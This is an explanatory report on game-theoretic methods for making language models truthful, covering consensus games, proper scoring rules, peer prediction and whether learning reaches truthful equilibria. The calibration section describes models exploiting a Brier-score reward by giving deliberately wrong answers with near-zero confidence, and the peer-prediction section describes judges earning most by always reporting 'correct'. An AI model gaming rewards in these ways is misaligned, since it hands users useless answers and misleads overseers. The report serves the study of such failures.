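# Game-theoretic alignment of language models and when learning reaches a truthful equilibrium

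## Language models as players, and what counts as truthful

Game-theoretic alignment tries to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give truthful answers by training them in a game. One model produces answers, other models judge them, and a fixed rule assigns rewards based on all their outputs. A learning algorithm then adjusts each model towards outputs that receive higher rewards. The designers hope that, under a well-chosen rule, truthful outputs receive the highest rewards, so that nobody has to check every answer by hand. This can fail if the rule rewards other behaviour, such as agreeing with everyone else, just as much. Even if the rule does favour truthful outputs, the learning algorithm may not reach them.

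Sun, Wu and colleagues, in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, divide the wider field into tests of how well models play known games, uses of game theory to improve models, and predictions of how models will affect markets and society. Alignment games belong to the second group. In a test of play, a model reads the rules in its prompt and picks a move, but in an alignment game the model need not contain any information about the game, because an algorithm outside it computes the rewards and makes the changes.

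### A model as a policy

Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y. A program then draws an output from that distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers write the distribution as π(y | x) and call it a policy. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of which city Barack Obama was born in, with Honolulu and Chicago among the candidates. Suppose a model's policy puts 70% on Honolulu and 30% on Chicago.

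The same model can also act as a judge. A user gives it the question and one candidate answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The model's policy is then a distribution over two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". This report calls a model, or a prompted use of a model, a generator when it produces an answer and a discriminator when it labels one. Jacob and colleagues point out that these two uses of a single model often conflict. The model may give an answer high probability under the generating prompt but label it "incorrect" under the judging prompt.

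A reward is a number attached to an output. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the outputs the policy would produce. One simple method, the exponential weights rule, multiplies each output's probability by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose a model is asked where Obama was born, and its policy gives the correct answer, "Honolulu", a probability of 0.70 and "Chicago" 0.30. If the reward is 1 for "Chicago" and 0 for "Honolulu", and η = 1, the first step raises Chicago's 0.30 to 0.82 and leaves Honolulu's at 0.70. After rescaling, Chicago has 54%, and a second step raises it to 76%. The rule uses only the current probabilities, the rewards and η, so it can make a false answer more likely.

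In these games, calling a model "self-interested" means only that the update moves its policy toward higher reward. The term does not assume that the model wants the reward or has motives of any kind.

An update can change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for every input, or only a table of probabilities for one question. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion of them, by training it on 20,000 questions, and the model then behaved differently on other questions too. Jacob and colleagues left the weights alone. For each question, they put the model's probabilities for a short list of candidate answers in a table and ran 5,000 rounds of updates on it. The next question starts from a fresh table and an unchanged model, which is why they call the method training-free,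 so any improvement is limited to the question at hand. Theorems about learning in games fit a table better, because they usually treat each probability as freely adjustable, whereas changing one weight shifts the probabilities of countless outputs at once.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, where an agent is an entity with preferences and utility is an abstract measure of those preferences. Here, a player is an agent, and its payoff is the number it tries to maximize. In the Obama example, the model is the only player and its payoff is the reward. A strategy is a complete rule for acting, possibly a random one, so a policy is a strategy.

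A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two engineers each pick file format A or B. Each earns 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. Both picking A is a Nash equilibrium. Both picking B is also one, because an engineer who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. Neither engineer has one, since the better format depends on the colleague's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soldier in a defensive line who comes close to having one. If the defence will hold anyway, staying adds risk for no benefit, and if it will fail, staying is even worse, so running is better either way. Every soldier can reason like this, and if they all do, the whole army runs, which none of them wanted.

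A payment rule is incentive compatible if each player does best by reporting its private information unchanged. The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at 100 can do no better than to bid 100, because bidding less risks losing the painting when it could have been bought for under 100, and bidding more risks paying over 100.

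In the auction this holds whatever the others bid, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Many rules give a weaker guarantee. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines incentive compatibility by the inequality u(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) ≥ u(rᵢ, c₋ᵢ), which means that when all the others report their information truthfully, player i's payoff from reporting its true information cᵢ is at least as high as from any other report rᵢ. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, but it does not establish which report is best when the others are dishonest, and a rule that satisfies it can also have several dishonest equilibria.

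### Truthful is not the same as accurate

A discriminator's signal is its private judgment about a task, which may be right or wrong. Its report is the label it submits to the mechanism. A report is truthful if it repeats the signal unchanged and accurate if it matches the facts.

Suppose a generator answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the discriminator's signal is "correct", a mistake many people would make. If the discriminator reports "correct", the report is truthful because it matches the signal, but it is false. If some payment rule induces it to report "incorrect", the report is accurate, but only because the discriminator misreported a mistaken signal. A payment rule for reports can at best elicit the signal the discriminator already has, and cannot correct it.

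Authors do not always distinguish the two meanings of "truthful." Chen and colleagues use "truthfulness" in their introduction to mean agreement with verifiable facts, but a few pages later they use it to mean that a discriminator reports its own judgment. Their theorems are about this reporting, while their benchmark scores measure agreement with the facts. Truthful reporting produces accurate labels only when the discriminator's signals are good to begin with.

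Nobody observes a language model's signal directly, so in practice researchers take it to be the label the model gives under a neutral prompt before any game begins. This working definition is somewhat shaky, because a model's answers depend heavily on whether the prompt asks it to generate or to judge.

### The easy case: someone later learns the answer

Scoring rules are an established way to elicit honest beliefs when the right answer eventually becomes known. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probability she states and what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower expected score.

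The Brier score is the usual example. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let q be the stated confidence. The score is −(q − a)², so the best possible score is 0. Suppose a discriminator believes an answer is 80% likely to be correct.

- Stating 80% earns, on average, −(0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = −0.16.
- Stating 100% earns −(0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1²) = −0.20.
- Stating 50% earns −0.25 whatever happens.

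With belief p, the expected score is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the score is highest at q = p. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between q and a, and exaggerating could reduce it. With a belief of 80%, the average penalty would be 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%.

The score also depends on whether the answers are correct. A forecaster who states 80% confidence in answers that are correct half the time averages −0.34, while stating 50% would average −0.25. Over many questions, training on this score moves stated confidence toward the fraction of answers that are correct.

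Most training of reasoning models uses a cruder reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and an admission of ignorance scores nothing. Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to this reward and had the model state a confidence with each answer. They tested it on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. Under the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 0.37 on average. Under the combined reward, it was no more often right, at 62.1%, but its confidence was far more honest, with a gap of 0.03. On six other question sets the gap was 0.21, which was smaller than the 0.46 under ordinary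 training but still far from calibrated.

Even here the choice of rule needs care. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect −0.24 at best. It can earn almost 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence near zero. The stated confidence is then honest, but the answer is useless. Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of being right. The honest attempt now earns 0.36, against 0 for the deliberate error. This repair does not work for every proper rule. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt at even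 odds earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even with the added 1, so the deliberate error again has the higher expected reward. Tan and colleagues found that models trained under such rewards do exploit them on some of the questions in ordinary datasets.

### The hard case, and an example to carry forward

All of this requires known correct answers, but alignment games are mostly for questions without them. Rewards must then depend mainly on the judges' reports, and one family of games rewards each judge by comparing its reports with those of other judges. A small example shows why this comparison could be informative.

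A generator's answers are correct half the time. Two discriminators each signal whether an answer is correct, and each is right 80% of the time for both correct and wrong answers. Among correct answers, and likewise among wrong ones, a mistake by one discriminator does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both discriminators signal "correct" in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of tasks because the answer is correct and both are right, and in another 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% because the answer is wrong and both are mistaken. The probabilities of the other signal pairs are calculated the same way.

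| | Second signal "correct" | Second signal "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| First signal "correct" | 34% | 16% |
| First signal "incorrect" | 16% | 34% |

Before the first discriminator receives its signal, it should assign a 50% probability to the second having the signal "correct". If its own signal is "correct", that probability should rise to 68% (34 out of 50). The two signals are correlated only because both depend on whether the answer is correct. A payment rule can use this correlation without anyone knowing the truth.

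When the two signals match, they are right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for either signal alone. In the other 6% of matches, two discriminators that report truthfully will agree and both be wrong, and no one could tell this from their reports. The 94% figure also assumes that the errors are independent. Two copies of one model would match on every task and still be wrong on 20% of them.

A discriminator's strategy in such a game is a rule that maps signals to reports. The discriminator can report the signal unchanged, swap the two labels, or ignore the signal and always report "correct" or always report "incorrect". It can also choose among these options at random. A strategy is consistent if the discriminator uses the same rule on every task.

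### An equilibrium exists, but does learning reach it?

A proof that truthful reporting is an equilibrium shows that players who are already truthful have no reason to stop, but not how they would become truthful. Suppose the two engineers both adjust by exponential weights with η = 1 and start with a 30% probability of picking format A. The average payoff is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so both shift toward B. The probability of A falls to 28%, then 25%, and eventually approaches zero. The dividing line is one third, so if both had started at 40%, they would have ended on A. The starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Here the equilibrium on B has a basin even though its payoff is half as large.

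*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exponential weights rule settles at a Nash equilibrium in symmetric games with two players and two actions, given a suitable step size and except in degenerate cases. Which equilibrium it reaches can depend on where it starts.

The most common guarantee for a learning rule concerns regret. Regret after T rounds is what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the other players' actual moves, minus what the learner earned. If the best fixed strategy would have earned 70 over 100 rounds and the learner earned 60, the regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A rule is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero (or below) as T grows. Total regret that grows like √T is enough, since regret per round then falls like 1/√T.

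This guarantee still allows poor outcomes. The two engineers who are stuck on format B have no regret, because picking B was each one's best reply to a colleague who always picked B. They could go on forever at half the payoff available to them. Regret evaluates each player's choices against the others' actual behaviour, so it doesn't account for what would have happened if everyone had behaved differently.

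No-regret play need not settle down either. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, no-regret play by both sides brings the time average of their strategies to an equilibrium, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) recall in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*. But the strategies themselves may cycle or even behave chaotically. For example, a player can favour heads for a long stretch and tails for the next, so that the average is one half even though the strategy keeps changing.

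In average-iterate convergence, the average of the strategies used during training approaches equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the strategies in use approach equilibrium and stay there. A developer who deploys the final model needs last-iterate convergence, because no one will run a model that plays the average strategy. Wang and colleagues note that outside zero-sum games, the average generally converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Such a pattern need not be a Nash equilibrium. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) discusses a refinement of exponential weights whose last iterate converges in zero-sum games, but the rate depends on the game, and no single bound covers all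 of them.

A better learning rule probably can't guarantee that players will always reach an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, and economists have often defended the concept by saying that players will eventually reach one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that for some games no learning process of a very general kind converges to the equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) qualify that result, noting that it relies on an unusual game with exact numerical ties and on a demanding definition of convergence. They describe processes that converge in all games without such ties, but show that computing even a single step is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. No known rule is both practical to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium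 in every game from every starting point, and they conjecture that none exists unless a class of problems widely believed to be hard turns out to be easy.

The positive results cover games with special structure, such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its strategy. To show that learning ends in truthful reports, one therefore has to find such structure in the game or restrict where learning starts. If the game has several equilibria, one also has to show that learning stops at the truthful one.

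## The consensus game between a generator and a discriminator

In 2023, Jacob and colleagues treated the conflict between a model's generated answers and its judgments of them as a game. Their method, equilibrium-ranking, computes an equilibrium between these two uses of the model and picks the answer on which they agree. According to Gordon's *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* (2024), the work won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023. Later work on answering questions through games often starts from this method.

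### One model, two answers

A language model often chooses a different answer when generating than when judging. In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) had two small LLaMA models answer questions both ways, and the two methods disagreed on 46% to 69% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

One cause is that a generator is more likely to produce an answer when its wording is common. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question about a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so a good discriminator should accept either, but a generator will produce the everyday phrase far more often. Recognising a fact may also be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering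 it.

Judging isn't always the better method, though. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them, but that a stronger generator is not necessarily a stronger judge. In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-7B did better by judging on one question set and by generating on another. Multiplying the probabilities from the two methods helped little, probably because neither was well calibrated.

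### The rules and the payoff

Each round of the game between the generator and the discriminator goes as follows:

1. A fair coin selects an instruction v, either "correct" or "incorrect". Only the generator receives it.
2. The generator picks an answer y from a fixed list, such as the options of a multiple-choice question.
3. The discriminator receives the answer but not the instruction, and guesses the instruction.
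4. Both players earn 1 if the guess matches the instruction, and 0 otherwise.

For the "incorrect" instruction, Jacob and colleagues usually just replaced "Answer:" in the prompt with "Incorrect Answer:". The expected payoff is the same for both players:

u(π_G, π_D) = ½ Σᵥ Σ_y π_G(y | v) · π_D(v | y)

Here π_G(y | v) is the probability that the generator picks y under instruction v, and π_D(v | y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v when it receives y. The factor of ½ comes from the coin flip that selects v.

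Suppose the generator answers "Honolulu" to the question about Obama's birthplace when the instruction is "correct" and "Nairobi" when it is "incorrect". Suppose also that the discriminator labels Honolulu "correct" and Nairobi "incorrect". The label always matches the instruction, so both players earn 1, the highest possible payoff.

If the players swap the cities, the generator answers "Nairobi" when it should be correct and "Honolulu" when it should be incorrect, and the discriminator labels Nairobi "correct". Every guess still matches, and both players still earn 1. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, as Jacob and colleagues point out. In this inverted equilibrium, the labels still separate the true answer from the false one, but they are consistently reversed.

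The payoff does not depend on where Obama was born. The discriminator can split four candidate answers into a non-empty "correct" group and a non-empty "incorrect" group in 14 ways. Each split supports an equilibrium with the full payoff, but only one puts the right answer alone in the "correct" group.

The game also has uninformative equilibria, in which the players' choices carry no information about the instruction. If the generator ignores the instruction and the discriminator always guesses "correct", both earn ½, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

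### A penalty for leaving the starting point

To steer the players away from such outcomes, Jacob and colleagues charge each player for moving away from its initial policy. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(π, π₁) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₁(y))

The divergence D is zero when the new policy π equals the initial policy π₁. Moving from 45% on Honolulu and 55% on Chicago to 99% and 1% gives a divergence of 0.74. The generator's payoff becomes u − λ_G · D, where D is computed separately for each instruction. The discriminator's payoff becomes u − λ_D · D, where D is computed separately for each candidate answer. A larger λ keeps a player closer to its initial policy.

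The initial policies come from the model, after one adjustment. For the generator, Jacob and colleagues divide each answer's probability under the given instruction by the sum of its probabilities under the "correct" and "incorrect" instructions, then rescale. This partly removes the advantage of common phrases. A common phrase with a probability of 30% under both instructions has a ratio of 0.5. A rarer term with 2% under "correct" and 0.5% under "incorrect" has a ratio of 0.8 under "correct", so it ranks higher.

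Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed the learning rule, piKL, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They applied it to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, where people can find a strong program hard to understand and cooperate with. They trained an initial policy to imitate human players and penalised departures from it. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and its average score against imitators was 1.4 times as high.

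In the consensus game, each player keeps a running average of what each choice would have earned. For the generator, after t rounds, this is

Q_G(y | v) = (1/2t) · [π_D,1(v | y) + … + π_D,t(v | y)]

and its next policy is

π_G,t+1(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q_G(y | v) + λ_G log π_G,1(y | v)] / [1/(η_G t) + λ_G] }

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one, and η_G is the step size. The discriminator uses the same formula with the roles swapped. In early rounds, the term 1/(ηt) is large and keeps the policy close to uniform. As t grows, that term approaches zero and the policy approaches π₁ · exp(Q/λ), the initial policy reweighted by average payoff.

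### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the two candidates are Honolulu and Chicago. Under the instruction "correct", the generator starts with 45% on Honolulu and 55% on Chicago, and under "incorrect" these figures are reversed. The discriminator starts by labelling Honolulu "correct" with probability 70% and Chicago with probability 30%. Both players use λ = 0.1, as in the experiments. This example uses η = 10 instead of the experiments' η = 0.1 so that the probabilities change visibly within a few rounds, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

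For the generator under "correct", the first average payoffs are 0.70/2 = 0.35 for Honolulu and 0.30/2 = 0.15 for Chicago.

- For Honolulu, adding 0.1 × log 0.45 gives 0.270.
- For Chicago, adding 0.1 × log 0.55 gives 0.090.
- Dividing both by 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2 gives 1.35 and 0.45.
- Since e^1.35 = 3.86 and e^0.45 = 1.57, Honolulu's new probability is 3.86/(3.86 + 1.57) = 71%.

The discriminator updates at the same time, using the generator's initial policy. That policy slightly favoured Chicago, so the discriminator's 70% falls to 54%. The next two rounds use averages over all earlier policies.

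| | Generator picks Honolulu when told "correct" | Discriminator labels Honolulu "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 70% |
| After 1 update | 71% | 54% |
| After 2 updates | 66% | 75% |
| After 3 updates | 75% | 81% |
| Equilibrium | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The game has corrected the generator's mistake. But suppose the generator starts with 70% on Chicago and the discriminator with only 55% on Honolulu. After three updates, the generator assigns Honolulu 19% and the discriminator assigns it 25%. At equilibrium, both assign it less than 1%. With equal settings for both players, they settle in this example on the answer favored by the policy that starts further from even odds, even if that answer is wrong.

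The penalty doesn't remove the inverted equilibrium. For the starting values in the table, the equilibrium conditions have another stable solution, in which the generator picks Honolulu 0.6% of the time and the discriminator labels it "correct" 1.6% of the time. Learning avoids that solution only because it starts on the other side of the dividing line. If λ exceeds ¼, only one equilibrium remains in this example, but the starting policies still determine which answer it favours. At λ = 0.3, the generator picks Honolulu about 71% of the time and the discriminator labels it "correct" about 82% of the time. If the starting confidence is reversed, the equilibrium favours Chicago just as strongly.

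Any truth in the selected equilibrium therefore comes from the starting model. The discriminator also doesn't truthfully report its original signal, because the game moves its label towards what the generator tends to produce. This improves accuracy when the generator has better information on the question and reduces it when the generator is confidently wrong.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues state three guarantees for piKL in this game. The first is that after T rounds with n candidates, a player's total regret is at most on the order of (2 log T)/λ + (log n)/η. Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 184 for 5,000 rounds, four candidates and their settings of 0.1 for λ and η, or 0.04 per round. Logarithmic regret is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out an inverted equilibrium, where the players have no regret, like the two engineers stuck on format B.

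Another guarantee is that average play approaches the set of regularised coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution σ over pairs of policies such that, for each player i and every fixed alternative policy π′,

E_σ[uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≥ E_σ[uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ)]

Here E_σ is the average under σ, and "regularised" means that uᵢ includes the KL penalty.

This condition is weak. If we ignore the penalty, the players could satisfy it by spending half their rounds in the Honolulu equilibrium and half in its inverted version, always switching together. Each would earn 1 in every round, while any fixed policy would earn ½ on average. But their average policies would be split evenly between the two cities and contain no information about Obama.

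The remaining guarantee is that, in the long run, the average policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at most about 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is very loose. A policy could stay within it while moving all its probability to any answer whose initial probability was above e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

None of this shows that the policies themselves settle. The 2021 Diplomacy paper has a theorem about approximate Nash equilibria, but only for two-player zero-sum games, and the consensus game is nearly the opposite because its players share a payoff. Jacob and colleagues rely instead on the fact that theirs is a potential game. In an exact potential game, whenever one player changes its strategy alone, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single function Φ:

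uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In the consensus game, Φ is the shared payoff minus both players' penalties. If the generator changes its policy, the shared payoff and its own penalty may change, but the discriminator's penalty stays the same, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the generator's payoff.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in potential games, mirror descent, a standard family of learning rules, never lowers Φ if the step size is small enough. Since Φ has a maximum, the policies cannot keep changing by large amounts. With a suitable choice of rule, players come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². With large steps, the learning process can become chaotic even in potential games.

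Jacob and colleagues note that this line of work would give last-iterate convergence for rules similar to piKL, but only if the penalty is smooth. The KL penalty is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. A small change to the penalty would fix this, but they did not test it because their runs converged well without it. Relying on that observation has some theoretical support. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that if all players have vanishing regret and their strategies settle, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. However, that equilibrium can still be inverted.

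### What signalling games add

The consensus game belongs to a family of games that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how words could acquire meaning by convention. A sender learns the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both earn a payoff if the act fits the state. In the consensus game, the two states are the instructions, the signals are the candidate answers, and the acts are the guesses.

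A signalling system is a pair of strategies that always succeeds. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates that with two states and two signals there are two such systems, which differ only in which signal stands for which state. If the signals start without meaning, neither system is more truthful than the other. The penalty in the consensus game gives the signals meanings from the language model at the start.

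Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied players who choose each option with probability proportional to the total reward that option has earned so far. This is like having an urn of coloured balls for each state and each signal, drawing a ball to make each choice, and adding another of the same colour after every success. Earlier work had proved that with two equally likely states and two signals, this rule always leads to a signalling system. If the urns start out equal, chance determines which of the two possible systems the players reach.

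Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff tends to rise during learning, but that in larger games players still have a positive probability of settling permanently on partial pooling, in which some states share a signal. For example, with three equally likely states and three signals, the sender might use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver always succeeds in state 3 but can only guess between the other two, so the success rate is two thirds. The sender can't fix this alone, because if it switched to signal 2 for state 2, the receiver would respond as if the state were 3.

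Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, reached a similar conclusion for evolving populations. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which many populations became stuck in partial pooling, but fewer did when learners made more errors. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* found that pooling becomes more likely when some states are more common than others.

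The standard consensus game avoids most of this trouble because it has only two instructions, which are equally likely. Hu and colleagues' theorem shows that, with two states and at least two signals, learning can settle only on arrangements that separate the states completely. A version with finer grades, such as "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect", would lose that guarantee. These results concern a different learning rule from piKL, so they indicate what can go wrong but don't predict how often.

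### Results on question sets

Jacob and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Running all 5,000 rounds for a question took only about 0.2 seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, RACE-High tests reading comprehension, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and HHH tests whether a model can pick the more helpful, honest and harmless reply. The last column uses the discriminator's policy after the game.

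| Question set and model | Generator, ordinary | Generator, adjusted, no game | Discriminator, no game | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The 7B model's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 47.3% to 58.3%, passing the 53.0% scored by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from comparing each answer's probability under the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, which raised the score to 56.5% without the game. Equilibrium-ranking, which uses the game, added the remaining 1.8 points.

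On MMLU with the 7B model, the game raised the generator's score by almost ten points but ended slightly below the discriminator alone. With the 13B model, the game beat every single-policy score by more than three points, which is better evidence for the method. One explanation is that the generator and discriminator make partly different mistakes, so answers that both support are more often right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found a similar benefit from training a model to generate and judge answers consistently, which improved generation by 14% and judging by 6.5% on average. It also notes that a model can be consistent while both its answers and its judgments are wrong.

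On HHH, compromise between the two players lowered the discriminator's accuracy from 69.2% to 61.1%. Jacob and colleagues raised it to 70.6% by setting λ_D to 1 and λ_G to 0.01, which keeps the discriminator near its starting policy and lets the generator move toward it. Choosing those values requires knowing which player is more reliable, and finding that out normally takes questions with known answers.

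The game gave almost no benefit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 20 chains of reasoning sampled per problem, equilibrium-ranking scored 15.1% and a majority vote over the final answers scored 14.7% for the 7B model. For the 13B model, the scores were 23.0% and 22.5%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Gordon attributes the difficulty to the generator being unable to produce wrong answers on request, which the game requires when it gives the "incorrect" instruction.

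TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the most relevant test of truth. The 13B model's score rose from 33.1% with ordinary generation to 39.8% with the generator's policy after the game, but the discriminator alone reached 39.1%. The 7B model's score rose by only about one point. The scoring was also crude, because an answer counted as right if its wording overlapped more with a list of true answers than with a list of false ones.

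### Later decoding games

Several later methods also use games to choose a model's output without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues reward the generator and discriminator for ranking all the candidates in the same order. Every possible order is then an equilibrium. With four candidates, one of them correct, there are 24 such orders, and 18 put a wrong answer first. To select among them, they start from the model's own policies and penalise differences between the players' probabilities. Each player responds to the other's latest policy instead of the average of all past ones.

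They prove that this process converges to an equilibrium and report that it usually does so within 100 rounds, whereas the consensus game fluctuated for about 3,000 in one of their examples. They list the consensus game as having no convergence guarantee, which overlooks the result about average play. Average accuracy over eight combinations of model and question set rose slightly, from 59.0% to 60.1%, but accuracy on RACE-High with the 13B model fell from 62.8% to 60.3%. Faster convergence does not make up for a bad starting point.

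Other researchers added judges, as Chen and colleagues did in their peer elicitation game. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, use three to check each step of a model's reasoning about an image. One judge scores whether the step matches the image, one whether it follows logically, and one whether it is relevant. If judge i's own score is ŝᵢ, its payoff for submitting sᵢ is

−(sᵢ − average of the others)² − λᵢ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)²

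This game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive λᵢ, and a short calculation finds it without any learning. Suppose the judges' own scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. At equilibrium they become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77, and the program rejects the step because the scores still differ too much. Three scores of 0.7 would pass, although the plain average is the same. (The equilibrium preserves an average weighted by λᵢ. Sinha and colleagues describe it as the plain average, but in their own example that rises from 0.70 to 0.71.)

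The method improved accuracy by up to 5.95 percentage points across six test sets. A unique equilibrium removes the problem of learning the wrong one, but three judges who make the same mistake will still approve a false step.

*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea within a single answer. Each position in the text is a player, and its action is the word or word fragment placed there. Its payoff is the log probability of that choice given the rest of the text. This is an exact potential game whose potential is the log probability of the whole text.

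The algorithm repeatedly makes a replacement at the position where it would raise the conditional probability most. If the increase is g, the probability of the whole text grows by a factor of at least 1 + g. Since no probability can exceed 1, the process must stop, and Jafari and colleagues prove that it reaches an ε-equilibrium after at most 2 log(1/p₀)/ε replacements, where p₀ is the probability of the first draft. The proof requires exact and mutually consistent probabilities. The models in their main tests are not guaranteed to provide these, so the researchers checked convergence by experiment.

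In one example, the small model GPT-2 first wrote that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The game replaced "Barcelona" with "Madrid", which made the sentence 1.26 times as probable. Jafari and colleagues note that the more probable sentence happened to be true here, but that higher probability does not ensure correctness.

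## Payments that compare one model's reports with another's

The consensus game rewards two players for agreeing, and its payoff doesn't favour the true labels over the reversed ones. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also compare reports, but are designed so that a discriminator earns most by reporting its own signal unchanged, even though nobody knows the right answers. Economists and computer scientists devised them for human reviewers, graders and crowdworkers. The theorems about these rules cover incentives at a given moment, and don't establish whether agents that learn from the payments end up truthful.

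In the earlier example, the generator is right half the time and the two discriminators are each right 80% of the time. Both signals are "correct" on 34% of tasks, both are "incorrect" on another 34%, and they differ on the remaining 32%.

### Paying for plain agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a discriminator 1 if its report matches the other's on the same task, and 0 otherwise. If both report truthfully, each earns an expected 0.68 per task. When one discriminator's signal is "correct", there is a 68% chance that the other's is too, so lying would cut its expected payment to 0.32. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium. But if both always say "correct", they match every time and earn 1 per task. This uninformative equilibrium pays more than the truthful one, and neither discriminator has to read the answers. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) note in *Peer Prediction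 with More Signals than Reports* that output agreement remains popular anyway because it is so simple.

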